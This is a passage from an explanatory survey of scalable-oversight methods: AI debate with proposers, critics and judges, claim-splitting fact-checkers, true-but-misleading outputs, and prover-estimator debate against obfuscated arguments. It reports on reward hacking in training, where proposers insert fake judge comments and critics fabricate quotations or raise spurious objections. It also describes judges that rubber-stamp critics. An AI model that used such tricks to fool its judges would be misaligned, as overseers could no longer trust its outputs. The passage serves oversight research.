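A correct objection can also have no effect. In another problem, the right output for n = 0 was 1, and the proposer's program was

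m = 1; while m < n, double m; print 4 × m

With n = 0 the loop never runs, so the program prints 4. The critic said that the program failed for n = 0, but wrongly gave its output as 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, could have checked this with one line of arithmetic. Instead, it wrote a table stating that the program had a special case for n = 0 and printed 1. The program had no such case. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

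### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help the judge. First, the critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. It isn't enough for models to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true in all five pairs and debate didn't help in all of them. Second, the judge has to check what the critic says instead of summarizing it. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed after consultancies, but only 31% after debates. The judges that benefited from debate did their own checking at least 88% of the time in both formats.

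Both conditions held for the three pairs that benefited and neither held for the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. The evidence on checking comes from a single AI reviewer, Claude Opus, and no person had verified its labels.

The results also partly conflict with the second condition. On the pairs that benefited, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer could have done about as well by using the critic's verdict directly. In their later post, the researchers say the judges were probably often "just rubber stamping" the critic. Rubber-stamping would still improve the verdicts as long as the critic is honest and usually right, but it offers little protection against a critic that misleads the judge.

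How much debate helps depends on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the larger Qwen pair's judge to distrust the proposer and look for a failing input. When the researchers removed these and related instructions, the judge's score rose from 69.2 to 77.4 after consultancy and from 83.3 to 84.7 after debate, which cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 7.3. Under the original instructions, the judge had been inventing bugs in correct programs, including an error that the previous line of code ruled out. The shorter instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because it more often returned verdicts that software couldn't read.

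The critic also helps less when the judge is better. With the original instructions, using Qwen3.5-122B itself as the judge raised the consultancy score to 80.5 and left the debate score almost unchanged, so debate led by only 3.3 points. With both the new judge and the revised instructions, the lead was 1.9 points and could have been due to chance.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference on the pairs that benefited from debate, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. For the smaller Qwen pair, rebuttals changed 104 rejections to acceptances and 28 acceptances to rejections, but didn't improve the judge's score. More text alone doesn't explain debate's advantage either. Adding a second consultant, who wrote and defended another answer, didn't significantly help the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller pair's verdicts worse.

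### Human judges and AI judges

All of those judges were AI models. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared AI judges with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements for three turns each. Each of the 507 people took part in one of five formats, and about half of those in each format began with a false belief about the subject.

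People who judged a debate alone were right 41.3% of the time before reading it and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy had no significant effect (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Debate corrected some mistakes, but guessing would have given 50%, so most people were still far from reliable. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss a debate after they had judged it didn't help further.

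AI judges gave mixed results. These are the figures for models that hadn't received instructions to hold a particular belief:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Most of these models were much more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate, though the paper's title could suggest the opposite. The models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, which left less room for improvement. The researchers also instructed some models to start from a false belief. With those instructions, debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse (13.1% to 8.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro better (3.5% to 20.2%). The instructions may have conflicted with the request to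 weigh the arguments, so it is unclear whether the results show how models revise beliefs they really hold.

The judges always had two supplied statements and knew the debaters had to defend opposite sides. The study therefore doesn't show whether debate would help people rule on an answer that a model wrote itself. A human version of the proposer–critic experiment would test that more directly.

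### What happens when the debaters train

Debate may stop improving verdicts on existing answers once models learn what persuades the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports an early training experiment that raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, but the judge was again choosing between two supplied options.

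In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on answers it wrote itself, using reinforcement learning with rewards from an AI judge (RLAIF). The model answered competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker judge, which didn't change during training, voted eight times on whether each final answer was right. The model's reward as proposer was r, the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, for which it received 1 − r. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

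Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, which was only slightly higher than the 72.6% peak without one. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

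Asking the judge which of two solutions was better led to reward hacking even faster than having it judge one solution at a time, because its preferences depended on things other than correctness.

Debate worked only after the critic was restricted. In early runs, critiques kept getting longer and the critic won almost every time. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues also made the proposer more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

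The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, but it conceded often early in training and rarely by the end. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected one. It learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, but also to complain about ambiguous wording. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, the critic fabricated quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer reply made this weaker judge more reliable, though it had made no difference with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in training than Elasky and colleagues' results on fixed answers suggest.

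In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic learned only slowly, even though the same model learned to classify the solutions accurately when that was its only task. Identifying a wrong answer and convincing a weaker judge that it is wrong appear to be different skills.

### Research plans and long agent runs

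None of these experiments tested debate on research plans, essays or long records of an agent's work. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic might find a hidden causal assumption in a plan or a confound in an experiment, but call this a hypothesis. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect when a question has no objective answer.

For an agent that takes many actions, Irving and colleagues proposed holding a separate debate about each one. That could take a lot of resources and might miss a problem that appears only when several actions are considered together. Elasky and colleagues instead suggest having a critic search the whole record for problems such as undocumented edits or attempts to hide a mistake, and show the judge where to look. Testing this would require some runs where the agent's wrongdoing is already known, and others without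 any wrongdoing, to measure how often the critic persuades the judge to reject good work.

Research plans are also harder to judge because a true objection may not matter. One failing input proves that a program is wrong, but every plan has limitations, and a critic that gains when the plan is rejected can always name one. A critic of the stroke memo could say that doctors had prescribed the drug mostly to patients with controlled blood pressure, or that the study included few people over 80. The judge might confirm both statements by looking at the study, but deciding whether either one undermines the conclusion takes much of the expertise that the original judgment required.

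## How is a long output split into claims that can be checked?

In decompose-and-verify, the judge is called the *verifier*. It is usually a language model with access to a search engine, and it looks for evidence for one short claim at a time.

### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a memo about an invented drug, Tolvexin, contains this paragraph:

> The Harlow study followed 4,200 adults for six years. Those who took Tolvexin had a third fewer strokes than those who did not. It was the first study to include patients over 80, and it reported no increase in serious bleeding. This is an encouraging result, and doctors should discuss it with their patients.

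A language model extracts short claims from each sentence of the output. It then rewrites each claim so that someone who hasn't read the output can understand it, a step called *decontextualization*. It drops the claims that no source could confirm, such as opinions and advice. A verifier looks for evidence on each remaining claim and marks it supported or unsupported.

| Extracted claim | Rewritten to stand alone | Evidence | Result |
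|---|---|---|---|
| The Harlow study followed 4,200 adults. | No change | The study's abstract gives 4,200 adults. | Supported |
| It lasted six years. | The Harlow study followed its participants for six years. | The abstract gives four years. | Unsupported |
| Those who took Tolvexin had a third fewer strokes. | In the Harlow study, participants who took Tolvexin had a third fewer strokes than participants who did not. | The study's results show 33% fewer strokes. | Supported |
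| It was the first study to include patients over 80. | The Harlow study was the first study of Tolvexin to include patients over 80. | A search finds nothing on the ages of patients in other studies. | Unsupported |
| Its authors reported no increase in serious bleeding. | The Harlow study's authors reported no increase in serious bleeding among participants who took Tolvexin. | The study's results show similar bleeding rates in both groups. | Supported |
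| The result is encouraging. | The Harlow study's result on strokes is encouraging. | None sought | Dropped as an opinion |
| Doctors should discuss the result with their patients. | Doctors should discuss the Harlow study's result on strokes with their patients. | None sought | Dropped as advice |

Splitting even this simple paragraph requires some judgment. The memo is unclear about whether the Harlow study was the first study of Tolvexin, or of any stroke drug, to include patients over 80. The model has to guess, and its guess determines which evidence is relevant. Leaving out the word "no" would also reverse the claim about bleeding. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) therefore requires claims to keep negations, quantities, times and words such as "may".

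### How the main systems changed the procedure

FActScore (2023) established the basic procedure. It splits a text into "atomic" facts, each with a single piece of information, and checks them against a trusted source such as Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) searches the web for evidence instead. According to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), SAFE may need 13 calls to check one claim: two to make it self-contained and check its relevance, five to write search queries, five to run them, and one for the verdict.

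VeriScore, also from 2024, narrowed extraction to claims about events or states that an outside source could confirm. It leaves out opinions, advice, hypotheticals and personal experiences, so the verifier can't mark "the result is encouraging" as unsupported just because no source confirms it. But this means VeriScore doesn't assess the advice in a medical memo, which may be the part that matters most to a patient.

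VeriScore is also slow. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average response has 14 sentences and 23 verifiable claims. VeriScore makes one call per sentence to extract claims, then one search and one verification call per claim, so an average response takes 60 calls and about 100 seconds.

VeriFastScore, a replacement for VeriScore, searches for each sentence before extracting any claims. A model with 8 billion parameters then reads the response and all the search results, and lists the claims and verdicts in a single pass. This is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. The two methods' overall scores had a correlation of 0.80, but of VeriScore's individual claims, VeriFastScore gave the same verdict on 66%, gave a different one on 17.6%, and omitted 15%. It is therefore better suited to comparing responses than to identifying which sentences to fix.

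Some of the newest pipelines still follow the 2023 design closely. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) combines VeriScore's instructions for extracting claims with evidence from Wikipedia and a FActScore-style verdict. Zheng and colleagues' system, EAVer, changes the design more. It groups claims about the same person or thing and rates its confidence in each claim. If its confidence is high for a whole group, it gives verdicts without searching. Otherwise, it searches for evidence on the group and writes a short summary that it can use for several claims. EAVer averages 3.1 searches per response, compared with 15.6 for VeriFastScore and 106.9 for SAFE.

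Skipping searches is safe only if the model's confidence reliably indicates when a search is needed. On a benchmark with labels from VeriScore, EAVer's accuracy was 85.1% on high-confidence claims, 67.3% on moderate-confidence claims, and 80.4% on low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that moderately familiar claims lead to vague searches. For example, a search about whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 returns pages that mention both 1921, the year of the prize, and 1922, the year he received it.

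### How good is the splitting?

Models can split simple factual text into claims accurately. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split 15 responses about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains into 410 claims. Two of the researchers checked the claims and found that all but one were faithful to the response and only three were missing. Thirteen of the 410 were accurate but hard to understand without the surrounding text. The sample is small, and encyclopedic text is probably easier to split than an argument whose sentences depend on one another.

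Even a rare splitting error can matter if it hides a mistake. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes how a splitter could replace a false birth date with the correct one. The verifier would then find support for a claim that the response never made. The system in *Retromorphic Testing* reduces this risk by showing the splitter no evidence. VeriFastScore lacks this protection because its model reads the evidence before writing the claims.

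Faithful splitters can still produce very different lists. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared splitters on six test sets. FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.9 claims per text, compared with 8.3 for VeriScore's. When three annotators rated a sample of the lists, FActScore's covered the content about as well as VeriScore's but nearly always contained overlapping claims. They also included trivial ones, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

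The method can also change the score a lot. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) compared several ways of splitting text, adding context and checking claims on the same set of biographies by 12 language models. The average share of supported claims ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%, even though the same model verified the claims each time. The lowest figure came from splitting sentences without adding context. The highest came from adding context to each sentence before splitting it, and also showing that sentence to the verifier.

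Repeated claims explain little of this difference. Removing duplicates cut the number of claims roughly in half but lowered the highest score only to 59.2% and the lowest to 32.3%. Context had a larger effect. When Wanner and colleagues rewrote claims to stand alone, about 16% of all verdicts changed from unsupported to supported, and about 3% changed the other way. The verifier rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted it once the claim named Susan Sarandon. It accepted a claim that "the sitcom" had featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor but rejected the version that named the sitcom.

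The added context can also be wrong. One rewritten claim gave a wrestler another wrestler's name, so the verifier rejected the true claim that he had begun his wrestling career. To avoid this, Wanner and colleagues show the verifier the claim with and without the added context and ask it to judge only the shorter version. Their examples support this, but they compared the methods' scores only with one another, not with human verdicts, so it isn't clear which method is most accurate.

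### How large should a claim be?

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure the size of a claim by its *atomicity*:

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

A claim's atomicity is 0 if it contains one fact, 1 if it contains two, and 2 if it contains four. Lu and colleagues found that the best number of facts per claim depended on the verifier. One small Llama model was most confident when each claim contained two facts, so FActScore's single-fact claims were too small for it.

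Splitting a claim into smaller ones can expose errors that a verifier would otherwise miss. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that a verifier may accept a three-part claim because the evidence strongly supports two of the parts. If the memo's first sentence were left whole, a verifier might accept it after confirming the 4,200 adults and miss the wrong length of follow-up.

But splitting can separate facts that only make sense together. A blood test result is hard to interpret without the normal range, and a generally suitable treatment may be wrong for a particular patient. Splitting "A because B" into A and B also removes the claim that B caused A, a problem the next section covers.

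Splitting may help weak verifiers most, since strong ones can already check several facts at once. Some results fit this. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting claims about numbers improved macro-F1 by 31.6% for verifiers trained to judge whether one text follows from another. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialized fact-checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four.

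In *Reasoning-CV*, Zheng and Lee (2025) found that splitting claims made a small verifier less accurate. MiniCheck-7B's average score fell from 73.3 to 65.7 when it checked split claims. The drop was largest, from 67.0 to 53.1, on the claims that required combining the most facts. Zheng and Lee also noticed that GPT-4o already checks each key fact when it reasons through a whole claim, so a separate splitting step may only add errors. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that models that reason at length about numerical claims also became less accurate when the claims were broken into yes-or-no questions, mainly because some questions distracted them from the central fact.

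The evidence also has to match the smaller claims. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims raised F1 by about 6 points on one dataset when each small claim came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when every small claim came with the evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, splitting without matching evidence lowered F1 by about 7 points.

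In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested how claim size affects fact-checking, using 276 medical answers that physicians had already checked fact by fact. Annotators combined the answers' 5,755 small claims into 2,524 larger ones, keeping together related facts such as a diagnosis and the findings that support it. Six models then judged the claims from memory. The table gives their F1 scores for identifying false claims, multiplied by 100.

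| Verifier | Small claims | Grouped by people | Grouped by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 40.1 | 30.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.0 | 38.9 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 34.4 | 40.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 33.1 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8 | 27.8 | 20.1 |

Every verifier did better on claims that people had grouped than on small claims, though the gains for the two Llama models could be due to chance. When GPT-5.4 did the grouping, only GPT-5.4 kept a clear advantage, and four of the other verifiers did worse than on small claims. GPT-5.4 also gained when other models did the grouping, so it probably did well because it is a strong verifier, not just because it was familiar with its own groups. The scores for automatic grouping leave out groups that mixed true and false facts, so the last two columns aren't strictly comparable.

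When Iqbal and colleagues rewrote the small claims to stand alone without combining them, they got about a quarter of the gain on the claims that people had merged. That part came from clearer wording, and the rest came from combining the facts.

### Learning the size from the verifier

Instead of choosing a size in advance, Lu and colleagues trained a small model to decide whether to split each claim further. They rewarded it when splitting made the verifier more confident, as measured by

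confidence = |P(true) − P(false)|

Measuring confidence doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true, and confidence was closely correlated with accuracy in the paper's data (0.88). On average, the method raised accuracy by 12 percentage points over existing ways of splitting.

However, a verifier can be confident and wrong. Magomere and colleagues tested the same method on long chatbot responses, and it split each one into fewer than two claims on average. The verifier then recognized 94% of the supported responses but only 8% of the unsupported ones. A verifier can easily miss one false statement in a long response when it judges the response almost whole.

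Magomere and colleagues instead rewarded their splitter for helping the verifier reach the correct verdict and for meeting a checklist of criteria for good splitting. The splitter produced 8.1 claims per text on average. Its macro-F1 across the six test sets was 71.8, compared with 69.8 for VeriScore's instructions and 65.9 for Lu and colleagues' method.

The checklist helped keep the splitter from adapting too closely to one verifier. When Magomere and colleagues left out the checklist while training a splitter that had no other training, the splitter produced larger claims. Macro-F1 fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on a set of general-knowledge responses unlike its training data. Even the full method did only slightly better than guessing on the long chatbot responses, recognizing 61% of the supported ones and 50% of the unsupported ones.

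### How often verifiers agree with people

Zheng and colleagues compared several systems with human verdicts on the benchmark FaStFact-Bench. In the false-accept rates below, a claim counts as wrong if people marked it unsupported.

| System | False-accept rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| VeriScore | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| FActScore | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without searching | 42.1% | 72.2 |
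| VeriFastScore | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer | 35.9% | 74.1 |

Even the best system accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. More searching didn't reliably help, since SAFE searched the most and had the highest false-accept rate. The exact ranking is less certain. Zheng and colleagues ran the older search-based pipelines with GPT-4.1 and scored only claims whose wording was close to the human annotators', so each system's figures come from a somewhat different set.

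When Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o recheck some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts, the two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of whole sentences. This suggests that small claims are easier to judge consistently, but two models can also make the same mistake.

People disagree too, especially when context matters. Iqbal and colleagues' annotators judged whether each medical claim was correct in general and for the particular patient. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.66 on the general question and 0.47 on the question about the patient. The annotators had seen the physicians' verdicts on the small claims, so people working independently might agree less.

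### Missing, conflicting and outdated evidence

"Unsupported" can mean that the evidence contradicts a claim or that the verifier found no relevant evidence. In the Tolvexin memo, the author should correct the length of the study, but might only need to look harder for evidence about patients over 80. A system with only two verdicts doesn't distinguish these cases.

Some claims look unsupported only because the verifier read a short search-engine excerpt that left out the relevant sentence. FaStFact, a 2025 system that *ElementCheck* (2026) describes, therefore collects longer passages from the documents themselves.

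Letting the verifier answer "not enough evidence" separates missing evidence from contradiction, but verifiers often use this option badly. Zheng and Lee report that, on claims about COVID-19, adding the option lowered GPT-4o's score from 67.9 to 58.4 and Llama 3 70B's from 71.4 to 64.4. Some decline is expected because choosing among three verdicts is harder than choosing between two.

Iqbal and colleagues tested a verifier that could search up to five times before giving a verdict or abstaining. When it answered nearly every claim, it did about as well as the same model without search. When it gave a verdict only if its confidence was at least 0.9, its F1 for false claims rose from 49.1 to 55.2 on the test set, but it left 39% of the claims unjudged. A person would still have to check those, and they may include the hardest ones.

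Conflicting evidence is hard to judge even when the verifier finds all of it. *QuanTemp* reports that partly incorrect claims are hard to verify because each part may need different evidence. In *Retromorphic Testing*, the verifier checks a claim against each passage separately and then against the full text, using the first result only as a hint. The full-text check can reveal a qualification in another passage, but not which of two contradictory sources to trust.

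A verdict also depends on when the evidence was collected. For some of their tests, Magomere and colleagues used a saved copy of Wikipedia, which makes results easier to reproduce but doesn't include later changes. If a correction to the Harlow study changed the number of participants from 4,200 to 2,400, a verifier with an old copy of the paper would still mark the memo's figure as supported.

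## What can be wrong with an output whose every claim is true?

A claim checker gives a perfect score to any output whose claims are all supported. But readers also draw conclusions from the order of the claims, the connections between them, and what the writer leaves out. The table shows five ways a memo about Tolvexin, the invented drug, could mislead a doctor even if every fact in it is true.

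| Error | What the memo contains | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Patients who took Tolvexin had a third fewer strokes." | Most of them already had their blood pressure under control. |
| Misleading order or cause | "The patient started Tolvexin. Her blood pressure returned to normal." | Her blood pressure returned to normal before she started. |
| Merged identities | "Dr. Harlow ran the study. Dr. Harlow has treated strokes for 30 years." | These are two different people. |
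| Misplaced emphasis | Six paragraphs on milder headaches and half a sentence on liver damage | The reader takes the liver damage for a minor problem. |
| Conclusion that doesn't follow | "Tolvexin lowers cholesterol, so it is safe for people over 80." | Both halves may be true, but the first is no reason to believe the second. |

To find these errors, someone has to check how the claims relate to one another or compare the memo with information it doesn't contain, because checking each claim more carefully doesn't reveal them.

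### True statements in a misleading order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie to test whether evaluators notice when events are presented in a misleading order. They had a language model split each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events. They then shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new story by adding them one at a time, as if they had happened in that order. In one example, Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and Amy later goes out with John. In the shuffled version, her outing with John seems to provoke the violence.

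The difficulty depends on the share of event pairs that are reversed. Ten events form 45 pairs. The easiest stories would have 36 to 40 reversed pairs, and the hardest only 3 to 6. The table shows how often an evaluator scores a correct summary above a shuffled one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Evaluator | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (single facts) | 50.85% | 49.65% | 50.45% |
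| AlignScore (single sentences) | 56.51% | 56.30% | 56.63% |
| GPT-4o-mini (whole text) | 68.77% | 58.57% | 64.23% |
| DoveScore (facts and their order) | 69.06% | 57.87% | 65.25% |

FActScore also used GPT-4o-mini, so the same model went from somewhat useful to useless when it checked one fact at a time.

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' proposed fix. It separates facts about events from facts that don't depend on time, checks them all, and compares the order of the events with the source:

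score = e × (share of events supported) × (share of event pairs in the right order) + (1 − e) × (share of other facts supported)

Here e is the share of all facts that describe events. Suppose a story has eight events and two other facts, all supported, but reverses one of the 28 pairs of events. Then e is 0.8, and the score is 0.8 × 27/28 + 0.2, or about 0.97. A single reversal can shift the blame for an assault but hardly lowers the score, which may be why DoveScore did no better than the whole-text check on the hardest stories.

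Asking a model about order directly may work better, at least for short texts. In *Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?* (2026), a model judged whether documents matched timelines of about six statements. In a check of 50 verdicts, including 25 where the model had found every statement supported but the order wrong, it agreed well with each of two human annotators (a kappa of 0.8 with each).

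Two successors to MontageLie, *Lying with Truths* (2026) and *VisualMontage* (2026), study how AI agents infer false stories from truthful fragments or authentic images. *VisualMontage* covers false beliefs about cause, intention, identity and place as well as order. Because some verdicts change even when the same question is repeated, it also compares how often that happens with how often verdicts change when the images are rearranged.

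### Lost and implied connections

Sometimes the output states the false connection outright, and splitting it into separate claims removes the connection. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and a splitter that extracts only those two drops "because", the word that makes the sentence false.

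Magomere and colleagues try to prevent this by having their splitter first list the relations in a sentence, such as cause, time, comparison and negation, and then write claims that preserve them. The splitter gets only two sentences of context on either side of the one it is splitting, so it could still lose a connection between distant paragraphs.

*ElementCheck* avoids most splitting. It draws a graph of the people, things and dates that a sentence connects. If the graph is in one piece and no two items are more than three links apart, the verifier checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks each link individually, with the full sentence as context, and searches again for evidence on any that remain uncertain. It had the best average results of the systems tested, across five underlying models. But it checks one sentence at a time, so it isn't designed to catch a story told in the wrong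 order.

Implied connections are harder to check, since there may be no word like "because" to preserve. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) discusses a sentence that mentions John and Marilyn's fight and their breakup. Readers will assume that the fight led to the breakup. If John had decided to leave before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though compatible with the facts. Translating it into formal logic doesn't help, because the logic represents what the sentence states and not what people infer from it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, accepts this as a limit on those methods.

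### One biography, several people

Chiang and Lee also showed that models merge people without being asked to. They collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia and gave models passages retrieved for each name. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that combined a swimmer's birth year, 1936, with an American football figure's death year, 1970. FActScore gave the biography 100%, because Wikipedia supports every fact in it.

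Their fix, D-FActScore, puts facts in the same group if a reader would think they describe the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches the group and checks all the group's facts against that page alone. Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |
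| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Llama beat Tulu on FActScore but lost to it on D-FActScore. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which raised its FActScore, but worse at distinguishing between people. An automated version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did but gave higher scores. Its score for Llama was 86.4%, so it showed only about half of the drop that the annotators found.

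These models are several years old, and newer ones may confuse people less often. The fix also depends on a separate page for each person. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out which pages describe the same person, and the model failed at that same task.

### Missing steps and missing facts

An answer can also omit a step between its evidence and its conclusion. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Yan, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a question about who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. The model's answer states that Steve Stevens played the guitar, that he released an album called *Atomic Playboys*, and that Warner Bros. Records belongs to Warner Music Group. It concludes that Warner Music Group is the owner but never connects Stevens to Warner Bros. Records.

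LogicScore splits an answer into claims and searches for a chain of shared names that leads from the correct answer back to the question. Gemini-3-Pro scored 92.85% on whether evidence supported its statements, but LogicScore found a complete chain in only 59% to 86% of its answers, depending on the set of questions. Some of those failures may not be gaps in reasoning, because a wrong final answer or a mistake in extracting the claims can also break the chain. A complete chain doesn't prove that the reasoning is valid either, because two claims can mention the same person without one supporting the other.

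Omissions can be much more serious than a skipped step. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured them using 100 cases drawn from real consultations between doctors and specialists. Specialists rated 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. These ratings made it possible to count the actions a model should have recommended but didn't.

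A study of 20 language models and four medical search tools found that following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, and checking the advice claim by claim would have missed them. Asking for more complete advice improved the general-purpose models but made the medical search tools worse.

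*IatroBench* (2026), another test of medical omissions, criticizes existing safety benchmarks for measuring the risks of what models say but ignoring the risks of what they leave out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) looks for omissions in news previews by comparing each preview with the full article. The full article and the specialists' list of actions both provide an outside standard for checking the output. Someone who asks a new research question usually has neither.

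Emphasis is even harder to reduce to yes-or-no verdicts, because no source specifies how much space a report should give to a risk such as liver damage. *ReportLogic* (2026) instead has a judge compare two research reports on broad qualities, such as whether the material comes in a suitable order and whether the conclusion matches the content. The judge can consider the whole report this way, but has to make many of the open-ended judgments that splitting the report into claims was meant to avoid.

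### A conclusion that needs 100 steps

In a biography, one wrong fact may do little damage, but one wrong step can ruin an argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 steps, and a judge's verdict on each step is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that every verdict is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To raise this to 95%, the judge would have to be right about 99.95% of the time on each step. Spot checks don't help much. If exactly one step is wrong, a perfect judge who checks ten steps at random has only a 10% chance of finding it.

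In debate, an opponent is supposed to lead the judge to the flawed step in an argument, but this works only if the opponent can find it. An *obfuscated argument* has a flaw that no participant can locate. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020, after it arose in human debates about physics questions.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains this with an example from arithmetic. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. A standard test quickly shows that the claim is false but doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a practical amount of time. The debater divides the possible factors into, say, 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At most two of these 1,000 claims are false. The opponent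 knows that at least one is false but not which, and a range picked at random will almost certainly contain no factor.

The judge can't just believe an opponent who reports a flaw somewhere in the argument, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument. Requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in checkable detail would avoid this problem, but for a large piece of software they might have to explain every line.

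### An opponent who doesn't have to find the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover–estimator debate*, which works like this:

1. The *prover* answers the question and splits the argument for its answer into subclaims.
2. The *estimator* gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right.
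4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer.

In the last round, the prover's reward is

direction × (verdict − probability)

The direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The verdict is 1 if the person finds the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. The estimator receives the opposite reward. Earlier rounds have smaller rewards, based on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next.

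Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, neither side knows which, and the estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one at random and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average it gains nothing by hiding the flaw. But if all ten subclaims are true and the prover knows this, it gains 0.1 every time, which gives the estimator a reason to raise its probabilities.

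The researchers prove a general version of this result. Averaged over many questions, an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep it from profiting by obfuscation. An honest prover can also win, but only if it knows the answers to all its subclaims and its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

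chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

for some fairly small number ρ. This has to hold however the errors are related.

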